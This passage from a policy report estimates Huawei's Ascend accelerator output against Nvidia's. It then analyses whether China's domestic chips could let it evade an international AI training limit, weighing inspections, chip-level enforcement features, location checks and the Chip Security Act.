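In H100-equivalents, an Ascend 950 counts as about 0.51, because an H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second to the 950's 1,000 trillion. The 910C has no built-in support for the 8-bit format, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead:

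780 / 989 ≈ 0.79

The last column of the table applies these ratios, and its total matches Epoch AI's.

| Memory | Accelerator | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
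| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Accelerators with foreign HBM make up about a third of the units but 43% of the computing power, because the older 910C is faster than the 950 by this measure. Accelerators with Chinese HBM provide only 14% of the computing power.

The largest entry is Huawei's plan to ship around 750,000 950PRs in 2026, which two people familiar with the matter described to Reuters that March (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). They expected mass production to begin in April and full shipments in the second half of the year. If "mass production" meant starting new wafers, the first accelerators would not be finished until December, based on JP Morgan's figure of eight months. So either Huawei started many of the wafers before April, or most of the 750,000 would arrive in 2027.

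For the 910C, Epoch AI starts with Huawei's assumed 80% share of the foreign stockpile, about 10.4 million stacks. By its figures, Huawei used about 7.6 million of them in late 2024 and 2025, including packaging losses. With eight stacks in each unit and a packaging yield of 80%, the remainder was enough for

(10.4 million − 7.6 million) / 8 × 0.8 = 280,000 units

The other 150,000 come from its highly speculative estimate of smuggling in 2025. Huawei's share of the stockpile is also uncertain. If it was 70% instead of 80%, the remainder would have been enough for only about 150,000 910Cs.

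Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM now looks too high. They would need 960,000 working HBM stacks, but CXMT was still making only trial quantities in the autumn of 2026, and Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator. Huawei's plans were also smaller, if the 100,000 units in the Bloomberg report were 950DTs. Excluding the accelerators with Chinese HBM would reduce Epoch AI's total to 1.26 million units, or about 760,000 H100-equivalents.

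Epoch AI notes that its total closely matches the 1.5 million Ascends that Huawei expected to ship in 2026, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. But half of Epoch AI's total is a Huawei target, so the match partly shows only that Huawei's plans are consistent with each other.

Huawei's expected revenue is a rough check on the estimate of 1.5 million accelerators. Tom's Hardware reported that the company expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. That would be only $8,000 per accelerator, far below the $20,000 Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. Two things may explain part of the gap: Huawei keeps some accelerators for its own cloud business, and the 950PR should be cheaper because of its memory. The revenue figure doesn't rule out 1.5 million units, but a smaller number would fit it more easily.

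The table compares the main estimates. The 2026 figures are forecasts, and Huawei has not published an actual total for the year.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department (Kessler) | 200,000 at most | | "Production capacity" |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 | Units shipped; for 2026, Chinese HBM only |
| Bloomberg's sources, in Gulf News | Up to 1 million dies | 700,000 units, or 1.6 million dies | Huawei's plans, including dies in stock |
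| Estimates cited in the H200 decision | | "A few million" | Capacity for 910Cs |
| *Wall Street Journal* | | 1.5 million | Shipments Huawei expected |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Units produced, with any memory |

### Nvidia's output

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s. Nvidia therefore makes about four times as many units as Huawei, and its average unit is between six and seven times as fast. Together these give Nvidia about 26 times Huawei's computing power, and Huawei's share is

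880,000 / 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

of Nvidia's output. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges it reaches only 6%. Leaving out the doubtful Chinese HBM lowers the share to about 3.3%, so the errors discussed above matter much more for Huawei's own total than for this comparison.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gave a lower estimate, which Feith (2026) cited in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. It expected Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s. It put total American production, which includes chips from designers other than Nvidia, at the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, so Huawei would produce 0.9% to 2.3% as much. This estimate may be closer to Epoch AI's than it looks, because Epoch AI's 1.07 million Ascend 950s equal about 159,000 B300s by 4-bit speed, near the top of the think tank's range.

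Huawei does somewhat better in memory bandwidth. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second. Together, the 1.5 million Ascends have the bandwidth of about 1.2 million H100s, or between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's total.

### The forecast that output would fall

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025. They expected foreign HBM to run out and CXMT to make about 2 million stacks of HBM, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. If Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right, total output nearly doubled instead.

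The forecast was right that HBM would remain the tightest limit. Excluding the 950PR, Epoch AI estimates 750,000 accelerators with HBM for 2026, slightly fewer than the 800,000 in 2025. Prices also point to a shortage. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), by September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, nearly twice the price that Epoch AI assumed.

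Patel and colleagues' figure for accelerators with Chinese HBM is also close to Epoch AI's 240,000, but largely by coincidence. They expected about twice as many stacks as Epoch AI's figure requires, because the 910C needs eight stacks and the 950DT only four. CXMT's slow start suggests that even Epoch AI's figure is too high. Patel and colleagues were therefore too optimistic about Chinese HBM, but far too pessimistic about Huawei's total output.

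Patel and colleagues' main error was to dismiss accelerators without HBM. They considered cheaper memory unsuitable for leading language models, whether for reinforcement learning or serving large numbers of users. Huawei found a use for it by designing the 950PR for prefill, which is part of that work. People who spoke to Reuters said that technology companies planned to use the 950PR more widely than earlier Ascends because it was more compatible with Nvidia's software and responded faster. Low bandwidth is a serious handicap in generating text, as Patel and colleagues argued, but it didn't keep Huawei from finding customers.

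Foreign HBM also lasted longer than the forecast, which had it running out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 430,000 910Cs still use it in 2026. Some of the difference comes from smuggling, which the forecast explicitly left out.

### How fast CXMT can expand

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so later output depends mainly on Chinese memory. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues forecast CXMT's capacity, in wafers a month, at the end of each year.

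| End of year | All memory | HBM | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

CXMT is growing faster than analysts expected. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would reach 490,000 wafers a month in 2030, but in June 2026 their firm expected it to pass that level in 2028. By the end of 2026 CXMT would have nearly as much capacity as the American company Micron, at about 385,000 wafers a month. Samsung would still have about twice as much.

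The share that goes to HBM is harder to predict. Ordinary memory earns CXMT higher margins than HBM and yields more than three times as much output from the same number of wafers. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, CXMT sets out how it will spend 29.5 billion yuan, mostly on production lines and improvements to its memory technology, without mentioning HBM. The forecast growth in HBM therefore depends largely on government pressure.

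Wang and colleagues also assume low yields. For eight-layer HBM3 they put CXMT's front-end yield at 35% and its back-end yield at 70%, which gives

0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 25%

That is within the range of later reports about HBM3E.

### Chinese HBM alone, to 2028

Epoch AI uses these wafer forecasts to estimate how many Ascend chips Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese designers compete for more. It also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

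Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches these capacities only at the end of each year, and it allows five months to turn wafers into accelerators. If capacity grows steadily, the accelerators finished in 2028 come from an average of about 60,000 wafers a month rather than 100,000. For 2026, these two adjustments cut the estimate by three quarters.

On these assumptions, Huawei would produce just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, which includes foreign HBM and the 950PR. It is about 1% of the nearly 100 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

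Epoch AI divides the gap with Nvidia into the amount of usable HBM and the computing power that each company pairs with every gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9.1 ≈ 100

China's growing HBM supply closes much of the first gap, but the second widens, continuing a long trend at Nvidia. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory capacity and bandwidth took more than three years to double. At those rates, computing power per gigabyte of memory grows by about 75% every two years.

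Epoch AI's forecast assumes an even bigger jump, because it expects Nvidia's main accelerator of 2028, the Rubin Ultra, to have only 256 GB of memory, rather than the roughly 1 TB in earlier reports. With 1 TB and twice the speed of the standard Rubin (the top of Epoch AI's range), it would have about half as much computing power per gigabyte. Nvidia could then make far fewer of these chips from the same amount of HBM, and Huawei's share could be closer to 2%. Part of the forecast gap thus depends on a design choice that Nvidia may still change, but even at the extremes of its uncertainty ranges, Epoch AI's forecast puts Nvidia more than 20 times ahead.

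The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth. Epoch AI expects accelerators with Chinese HBM to provide as much bandwidth as 2.8 million H100s in 2028, or 3.2% of Nvidia's output.

### More smuggling, or a much larger memory industry

In Epoch AI's second scenario, intended as an implausible extreme, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. Its output rises to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte, and smuggled HBM can cost several times the normal price.

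The volume Huawei would have to smuggle is an even bigger obstacle. Epoch AI assumes that in 2028 Nvidia uses 44% of the world's HBM, 11 times as much as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers. Huawei's Chinese supply would then be about 4% of the world total, so it would have to smuggle about another 40% to match Nvidia. Diverting that much would leave the largest accelerator companies visibly short of memory.

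In the third scenario, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies can process 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and put 30% of them into HBM. That gives 600,000 HBM wafers a month, about 18 times the level expected for the end of 2026. Huawei would make only the Ascend 980, which Epoch AI assumes is eight times as fast as the 950 and has 384 GB of memory. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

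Epoch AI calls this calculation rough and the wafer figure optimistic. Some other estimates put China's total at 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of 2030. If the same share went to HBM, the range would fall to about 8 to 13 million H100-equivalents.

The scenario also assumes that Huawei can get enough compute dies. At Epoch AI's assumed defect density, a wafer yields about 25 Ascend 950s before packaging losses. If SMIC's next process fits 20% more computing power into the same area, 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents would take about 66,000 to 99,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's total capacity at 7nm and below would be 80,000 wafers a month in 2027. Better yields or designs would reduce the number of wafers needed, but if HBM became abundant, compute dies could again be the main limit on production.

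### Why output could grow faster

Forecasters have already underestimated Huawei. The Commerce Department's highest estimate of Ascend production in 2025 was about a quarter of later estimates, and Patel and colleagues did not anticipate the 950PR. Huawei found ways around shortages that forecasters had treated as fixed limits.

Huawei may also make a version of the 950's successor, the Ascend 960, without HBM. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap that later accelerators would use other types of memory, but in September 2026 Huawei announced two versions of the 960, as it had for the 950. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the 960DT will launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. If the 960PR also uses no HBM, Huawei could keep making large numbers of accelerators that Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 leaves out.

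*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the 960DT is also nine months ahead of schedule. An earlier launch won't necessarily increase total computing power, because the supply of HBM is limited. If a chip is twice as fast but needs twice as much HBM, the same supply is enough for only half as many chips, and their total computing power is unchanged. Peddie also reports that Huawei admitted at the same event that it could not meet demand.

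China could also decide to make more HBM. Patel and colleagues think CXMT could produce tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of its wafers. CXMT would first have to convert production lines that now make ordinary memory, but Japanese suppliers can still sell it some of the best machines for making vias. It can do without the newest stacking machines, because older ones are slower but don't cost much more to use. Reaching its 2027 yield target would also help, though Epoch AI's forecast already includes some improvement in yield.

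SMIC may expand faster too. Tom's Hardware describes a Chinese goal of raising 7nm and 5nm production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and then to 500,000 by 2030. Production of 100,000 wafers a month would roughly cover the compute dies in Epoch AI's 2030 scenario. Reaching 500,000 would far exceed that need, but it would require an enormous number of chipmaking machines, most of which China still imports.

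Better software would get more useful computing power from the same number of chips. Chinese AI companies are short of computing power, which gives them a strong reason to adapt their models to Ascend and help Huawei fix its tools. If Ascend chips ran at 40% of their peak speed instead of 30%, Huawei's customers would gain as much computing power as if Huawei had made a third more chips.

Suppose that in 2028 Huawei gets twice as much Chinese HBM as Epoch AI expects and also makes a million accelerators without HBM, each twice as fast as a 950. The accelerators with HBM would provide about 2 million H100-equivalents, and those without it about 1 million. Before packaging losses, Huawei would need roughly 20,000 wafers a month for the compute dies, which is the most that Ascend gets in Patel and colleagues' baseline. Huawei's output would be more than three times the 2026 estimate, but only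 about 3% of Nvidia's.

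## What independent chips would do to an AI agreement enforced through hardware

In an open race, a company with 3% of Nvidia's output would be far behind. An agreement that limits AI training changes the comparison, because everyone who complies has to hold back. A country that wanted to break the agreement would need only enough chips to exceed the limit. The argument that China could escape a hardware-enforced agreement in this way has four premises:

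1. The agreement binds only chips that carry an enforcement feature.
2. The country can make chips without the feature.
3. It can make enough of them to break the agreement.
4. It can do so undetected, or at a cost it is willing to bear.

Huawei controls the Ascend's design, so China can already make chips without the enforcement feature, although manufacturing them still depends on imported machines. The other premises are less certain.

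### Agreements that cover chips without the feature

Almost no accelerator in use today has a feature secure enough to enforce a treaty. The H100 has counters that record how many operations it performs, but Ansari points out that engineers designed them for debugging and that firmware can access them. A government that has the chips could probably falsify the count. An agreement that covered only chips with a secure meter would at first exclude nearly all the world's accelerators, including American ones.

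Most published proposals also use other methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Four include verification by the chip itself and three include offline licensing, but seven include on-site inspectors. In the strictest design, every accelerator has to be in a monitored data centre, whoever made it, and its owner has to switch it off if inspectors can't tell what it is doing. These rules would apply even to an Ascend chip without a licensing circuit.

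*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors could check chips they don't trust. A network tap, which both sides have examined beforehand, intercepts the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the work the operator has declared. Inspectors could also repeat some of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust, to confirm the stated results, and use power meters to estimate how much computing the data centre did in total. If the declared work accounts for only 70% of that total, the operator has to explain the rest. Engineers could add some of these devices to existing chips, but have yet to build or stress-test many of them.

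A cruder method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. Generated text could still pass through the slow link, since it takes up only a few bytes per token. But the link would slow training across groups, which have to keep exchanging corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with 32 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 64 GB. The method requires physical access to the data centre but not access to the operator's code. It would hurt Huawei more than Nvidia, because Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking thousands of them.

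Most proposals would also cover chips that lack the enforcement feature. But checking those chips requires inspectors or instruments inside Chinese data centres, and these can't check a data centre that nobody has declared or found.

### How far 240,000 accelerators would get

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM. They would equal about 120,000 H100s, or 0.5% of Nvidia's output for the year. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the chips ran at 40% of peak speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they would perform

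120,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ operations

Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits above which four draft agreements would prohibit training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets the lowest, at 10²⁴ operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets its limit at 10²⁵, and *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both set theirs at 10²⁷. In 100 days, the Chinese chips would perform about 400 times as many operations as the lowest limit allows, 40 times as many as the middle one and two-fifths as many as the highest. They would need about eight months to pass the highest limit.

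The table shows how many 950DTs a country would need to reach each limit in 100 days. The last column uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents. Ascends would probably draw more power.

| Training limit (operations) | Ascend 950DTs needed | H100-equivalents | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 590 | 290 | 0.3 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 5,900 | 2,900 | 3 MW |
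| 10²⁷ | 590,000 | 290,000 | 290 MW |

The real total could be much lower than 4 × 10²⁶. The estimate of 240,000 accelerators is probably too high, because Chinese HBM production has started slowly. Huawei also sells its chips to companies that use them to run finished models, so the government would have to take the chips from those companies.

Running all of them as one system would be harder still. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips, so 240,000 would fill about 30 of these systems, with slower connections between systems than within them. If each chip failed once in five years on average, one would fail about every 11 minutes. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on an earlier Ascend chip in 2025, and nobody has publicly shown that the 950 can train a leading model at this scale, so 40% utilisation is a generous assumption.

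These problems matter a great deal at a limit of 10²⁷ but much less at a lower one. A quarter of the chips at half the utilisation would still produce a total of about 5 × 10²⁵, five times a limit of 10²⁵. A smaller cluster would also avoid most of the engineering difficulties, since 5,900 chips fit in a single SuperPoD.

Other calculations give higher totals. If developers trained in 8-bit numbers, the same 950DTs would perform twice as many operations, so an agreement would have to specify how to count operations. Huawei also planned to ship 750,000 of the slower 950PR in 2026. These could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days if they trained as efficiently as the 950DT, but their low memory bandwidth makes that doubtful. If Epoch AI's forecast is right, by 2028 one year's output of accelerators with Chinese HBM could perform more than 3 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days.

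China therefore has, or will soon have, enough chips of its own to violate the stricter drafts. But those drafts would be difficult to enforce even if China had no chip factories, because the few hundred or few thousand accelerators needed to violate them could come from smugglers or from stocks that a government failed to declare. Domestic production matters most at limits near 10²⁷ FLOP, which a country would need hundreds of thousands of chips to exceed.

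### Hiding a data centre

The highest limit is also the easiest to enforce, because a 290-megawatt data centre is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. At that size, a data centre usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place beside such a small building. A 1-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A 0.1-megawatt site fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

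The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold comes mostly from one open-source classifier. It found every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the sites in the sample were not ones a government was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could deliberately conceal sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult.

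Aircraft could take closer pictures, and electricity records could reveal a large load that hardly changes between day and night, but China could refuse access to its airspace and its utilities' records. A government could also divide the chips among many sites. The 120,000 H100-equivalents would fit in 24 data centres of about 5 megawatts each, all below the size that satellites reliably detect. Training across them would be slower, but Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one.

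For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for data centres. That requires a reliable count of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips have identifiable owners. They think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

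Even the number of Ascends produced is uncertain, with estimates for 2025 differing by a factor of four. If China declared 400,000, outsiders would have no good way to tell whether it had left out another 400,000. Used together, those undeclared 910Bs and 910Cs could far exceed every limit except perhaps 10²⁷.

### Visible factories with uncertain output

The strongest reply to the escape argument is that advanced chip factories are few, large and hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new accelerator from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre, and halting production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. They conclude that a hidden factory can't make frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex to conceal, and they expect this to remain true for several years.

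Hidden factories could matter later if the limit falls. Better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so an agreement would have to lower its limit to keep preventing dangerous systems. If the requirement halved every year, a limit of 10²⁷ operations would have to fall to 10²⁵ in less than seven years, and a violation would need about 3 megawatts instead of 290. Simpler factories might then make enough chips for a violation. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to become a problem first, because they would be smaller than any factory that could supply them.

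The case for monitoring rests on the industry's concentration in a few companies, mainly TSMC, ASML and three makers of HBM. China is building a second supply chain without most of them. That chain is also concentrated, so inspectors would have few sites to visit, but they would need Beijing's permission to enter. Foreign governments could deny China chipmaking machines, but they couldn't order SMIC to stop production the way Taiwan could order TSMC or the Netherlands could order ASML.

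The history of Ascend also shows that outsiders can know about a factory and still learn little about what it produces. SMIC had reportedly been making its mining chip for about a year before TechInsights identified it. Even TSMC, with full access to its own production lines, made millions of dies that ended up with Huawei. Inspectors would need to know how many dies left each factory and where they went.

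Poor yields would make that count harder. If a factory told inspectors that 20% of its dies work when 25% do, it could declare enough good dies for 240,000 accelerators and divert enough for another 60,000, about ten times the number needed to reach 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who checked only the number of wafers would miss this. Inspectors would have to watch the dies being tested and the rejects being destroyed, because otherwise someone could later sort the good dies from the scrap.

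The factory's partners would also have to divert memory. CXMT's uncertain HBM yield would make this harder to detect, and cheaper memory like the 950PR's would be easier to obtain. Packaging plants would be worth inspecting because the dies and memory are joined there. But a government could stockpile dies and memory before an agreement took effect and package them later, as Huawei did with its TSMC-made dies. Inspectors monitoring factories could control the production of new chips, but they couldn't find an existing stockpile.

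### The cost of being caught

A government might also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors and using accelerators in known data centres. At the rate in the calculation above, 240,000 Ascend 950DTs would pass a limit of 10²⁴ operations in about six hours and a limit of 10²⁵ in two and a half days. If the limit were 10²⁷, other governments would have months to respond.

An operating licence built into a chip has an advantage over inspection because the chip stops by itself when the licence runs out. After an inspector reports a violation, somebody still has to stop it. Ascends without such a licence would keep running until China switched them off or another country cut their power by force.

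Other governments could still punish a violation. They could abandon the limit themselves, leaving the country that broke it to face competitors with more than 20 times as many H100-equivalents. They could also withhold machines, parts and photoresist from its chip factories. Faisal reports that negotiators have softened the MATCH Act, so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from doing so as earlier planned. Requiring permission is more useful than a ban for enforcing an agreement, because Washington can threaten to stop the servicing only if it is still going on.

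Whether the government would accept these losses depends on what it expects to gain. If it believed that one large training run would give it a decisive military advantage, it might be willing to lose some chip production over the following years. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say what response would deter a violation. To deter violations of the stricter limits, the response would have to be very fast or so severe that no government would risk it.

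### A feature that both sides could trust

If China agreed, its factories could also build an enforcement feature into Ascend chips. This would answer the escape argument more directly than inspections, because chips China made independently would have the feature too. But China would worry that an American circuit contained a backdoor for spying or sabotage, and the United States would worry that a circuit made by SMIC reported whatever Beijing wanted.

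Baker and colleagues consider untrusted suppliers one of the severe security problems with features built into chips. They propose publishing the designs so that experts from many countries could examine them. Inspectors would then scan finished chips to check that their layout matched the design, which nobody can yet do reliably at scale.

Inspectors could scan a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of the chips were altered, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip 95% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. But inspectors can sample only the chips that the country presents, so they would not catch a secret batch made without the feature.

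A separate security processor might be easier to agree on than a circuit spread across the compute die. Ansari describes a design in which this processor sits with the accelerator in a sealed enclosure and monitors the instructions and data going in and out. Huawei could then keep its own compute die, and both governments could examine the security processor, which could use an open-source design such as OpenTitan. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. If an enclosure detected tampering, it could destroy the chip. Ansari warns that the processor would be a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much it would slow the accelerator.

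Ansari argues that the enclosure need only meet the standard nuclear inspectors use, which is that tampering should leave evidence. This suits an agreement between governments, since a state with enough time and equipment might eventually open any enclosure. It works only if inspectors return often enough to see the damage before the chips are used for something that can't be undone.

The two sides would also have to decide who could switch chips off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would keep Washington from shutting down Chinese data centres by itself. But if China's approval were always necessary, China could block enforcement against itself. Licences that expire automatically would avoid that problem, but Beijing would have to accept relying on other countries to renew them, after spending years and large sums trying to end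 its dependence on foreign chips.

### The Chip Security Act

The closest thing to a mandatory enforcement feature is a requirement in an American bill to verify the location of exported chips. It is meant to stop smuggling and does not implement any international agreement. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

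Congressional leaders have agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on December 3. Congress had not passed the package by December 5, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The measures therefore have a good chance of becoming law, though their wording could still change.

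The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that periodic visits by inspectors would satisfy this requirement, as would location checks. Rehman objects that companies could move incriminating items off-site before the inspectors arrived, and would prefer random inspections or ones at very short notice. If the department required only inspections, the chips would not need any new function.

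Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must have come from less than 100 kilometres away. A slower reply is harder to interpret, because network delays can make a nearby chip seem distant. Using several servers can narrow down the location. If somebody extracts the key, another device can answer in the chip's place.

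Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would usually be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. A location check would not show what the chip was computing, so an agreement to limit training would need much more than the Act requires.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group whose members include Nvidia, opposed the requirement and called it "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia privately told him it could be done, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to a request to confirm it.

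Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On November 30 the company said it would require AI-focused cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their processors are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Nvidia gave no start date.

### Does tracking push China towards its own chips?

Features that Washington requires could weaken a future agreement by making foreign chips less attractive to China. In July 2025, about ten weeks after Huizenga introduced the bill, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors. A Chinese company that expects Washington to track its accelerators, or someday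 disable them, has a good reason to buy Ascends even if they are slower. Each purchase also gives Huawei money and more experience with customers' software.

Supporters of the bill think it would have the opposite effect. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argues that without location checks the United States must either restrict exports broadly, which increases demand for Chinese chips, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling. With the checks, the Center argues, the country could safely sell more chips abroad. The argument is strongest for countries such as Malaysia, where American officials mainly worry that buyers will pass the chips on. It applies less to China itself, because the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of the best chips there with or without tracking.

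American export bans therefore work against a future agreement enforced through chip features. They keep the number of accelerators in China down, but they also increase the share that Huawei designed. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, Faisal reports, although it still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the latest quarter. If China buys few new American accelerators, new features in them will give Washington little control over Chinese AI.

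The main objection is that Beijing wants self-sufficiency whatever features American chips contain, and the order of events supports this. Hefei helped found CXMT in 2016, Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in 2019, and SMIC was working on its 7nm-class processes by early 2020, all years before the Chip Security Act. The bans on selling foreign chips and machines to Huawei and SMIC gave China a much stronger reason to make its own than a location check would.

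Beijing's behaviour since it complained about the H20 also suggests that tracking is a secondary concern. In January 2026 China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner, which described the decision as an attempt to balance China's need for AI chips against developing its own industry. The House bill was still pending, so the risk of tracking remained. The government seems to allow foreign chips when it needs them and discourage them when it wants to protect Chinese suppliers, and fears about backdoors give it a convenient reason to discourage them.

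Tracking requirements probably strengthen a Chinese policy that would exist anyway. They are unlikely to increase Ascend production much in the next few years, because Huawei already can't make enough accelerators for its customers. More buyers would at first raise prices and lengthen waits, although the extra revenue could later help pay for new factories.
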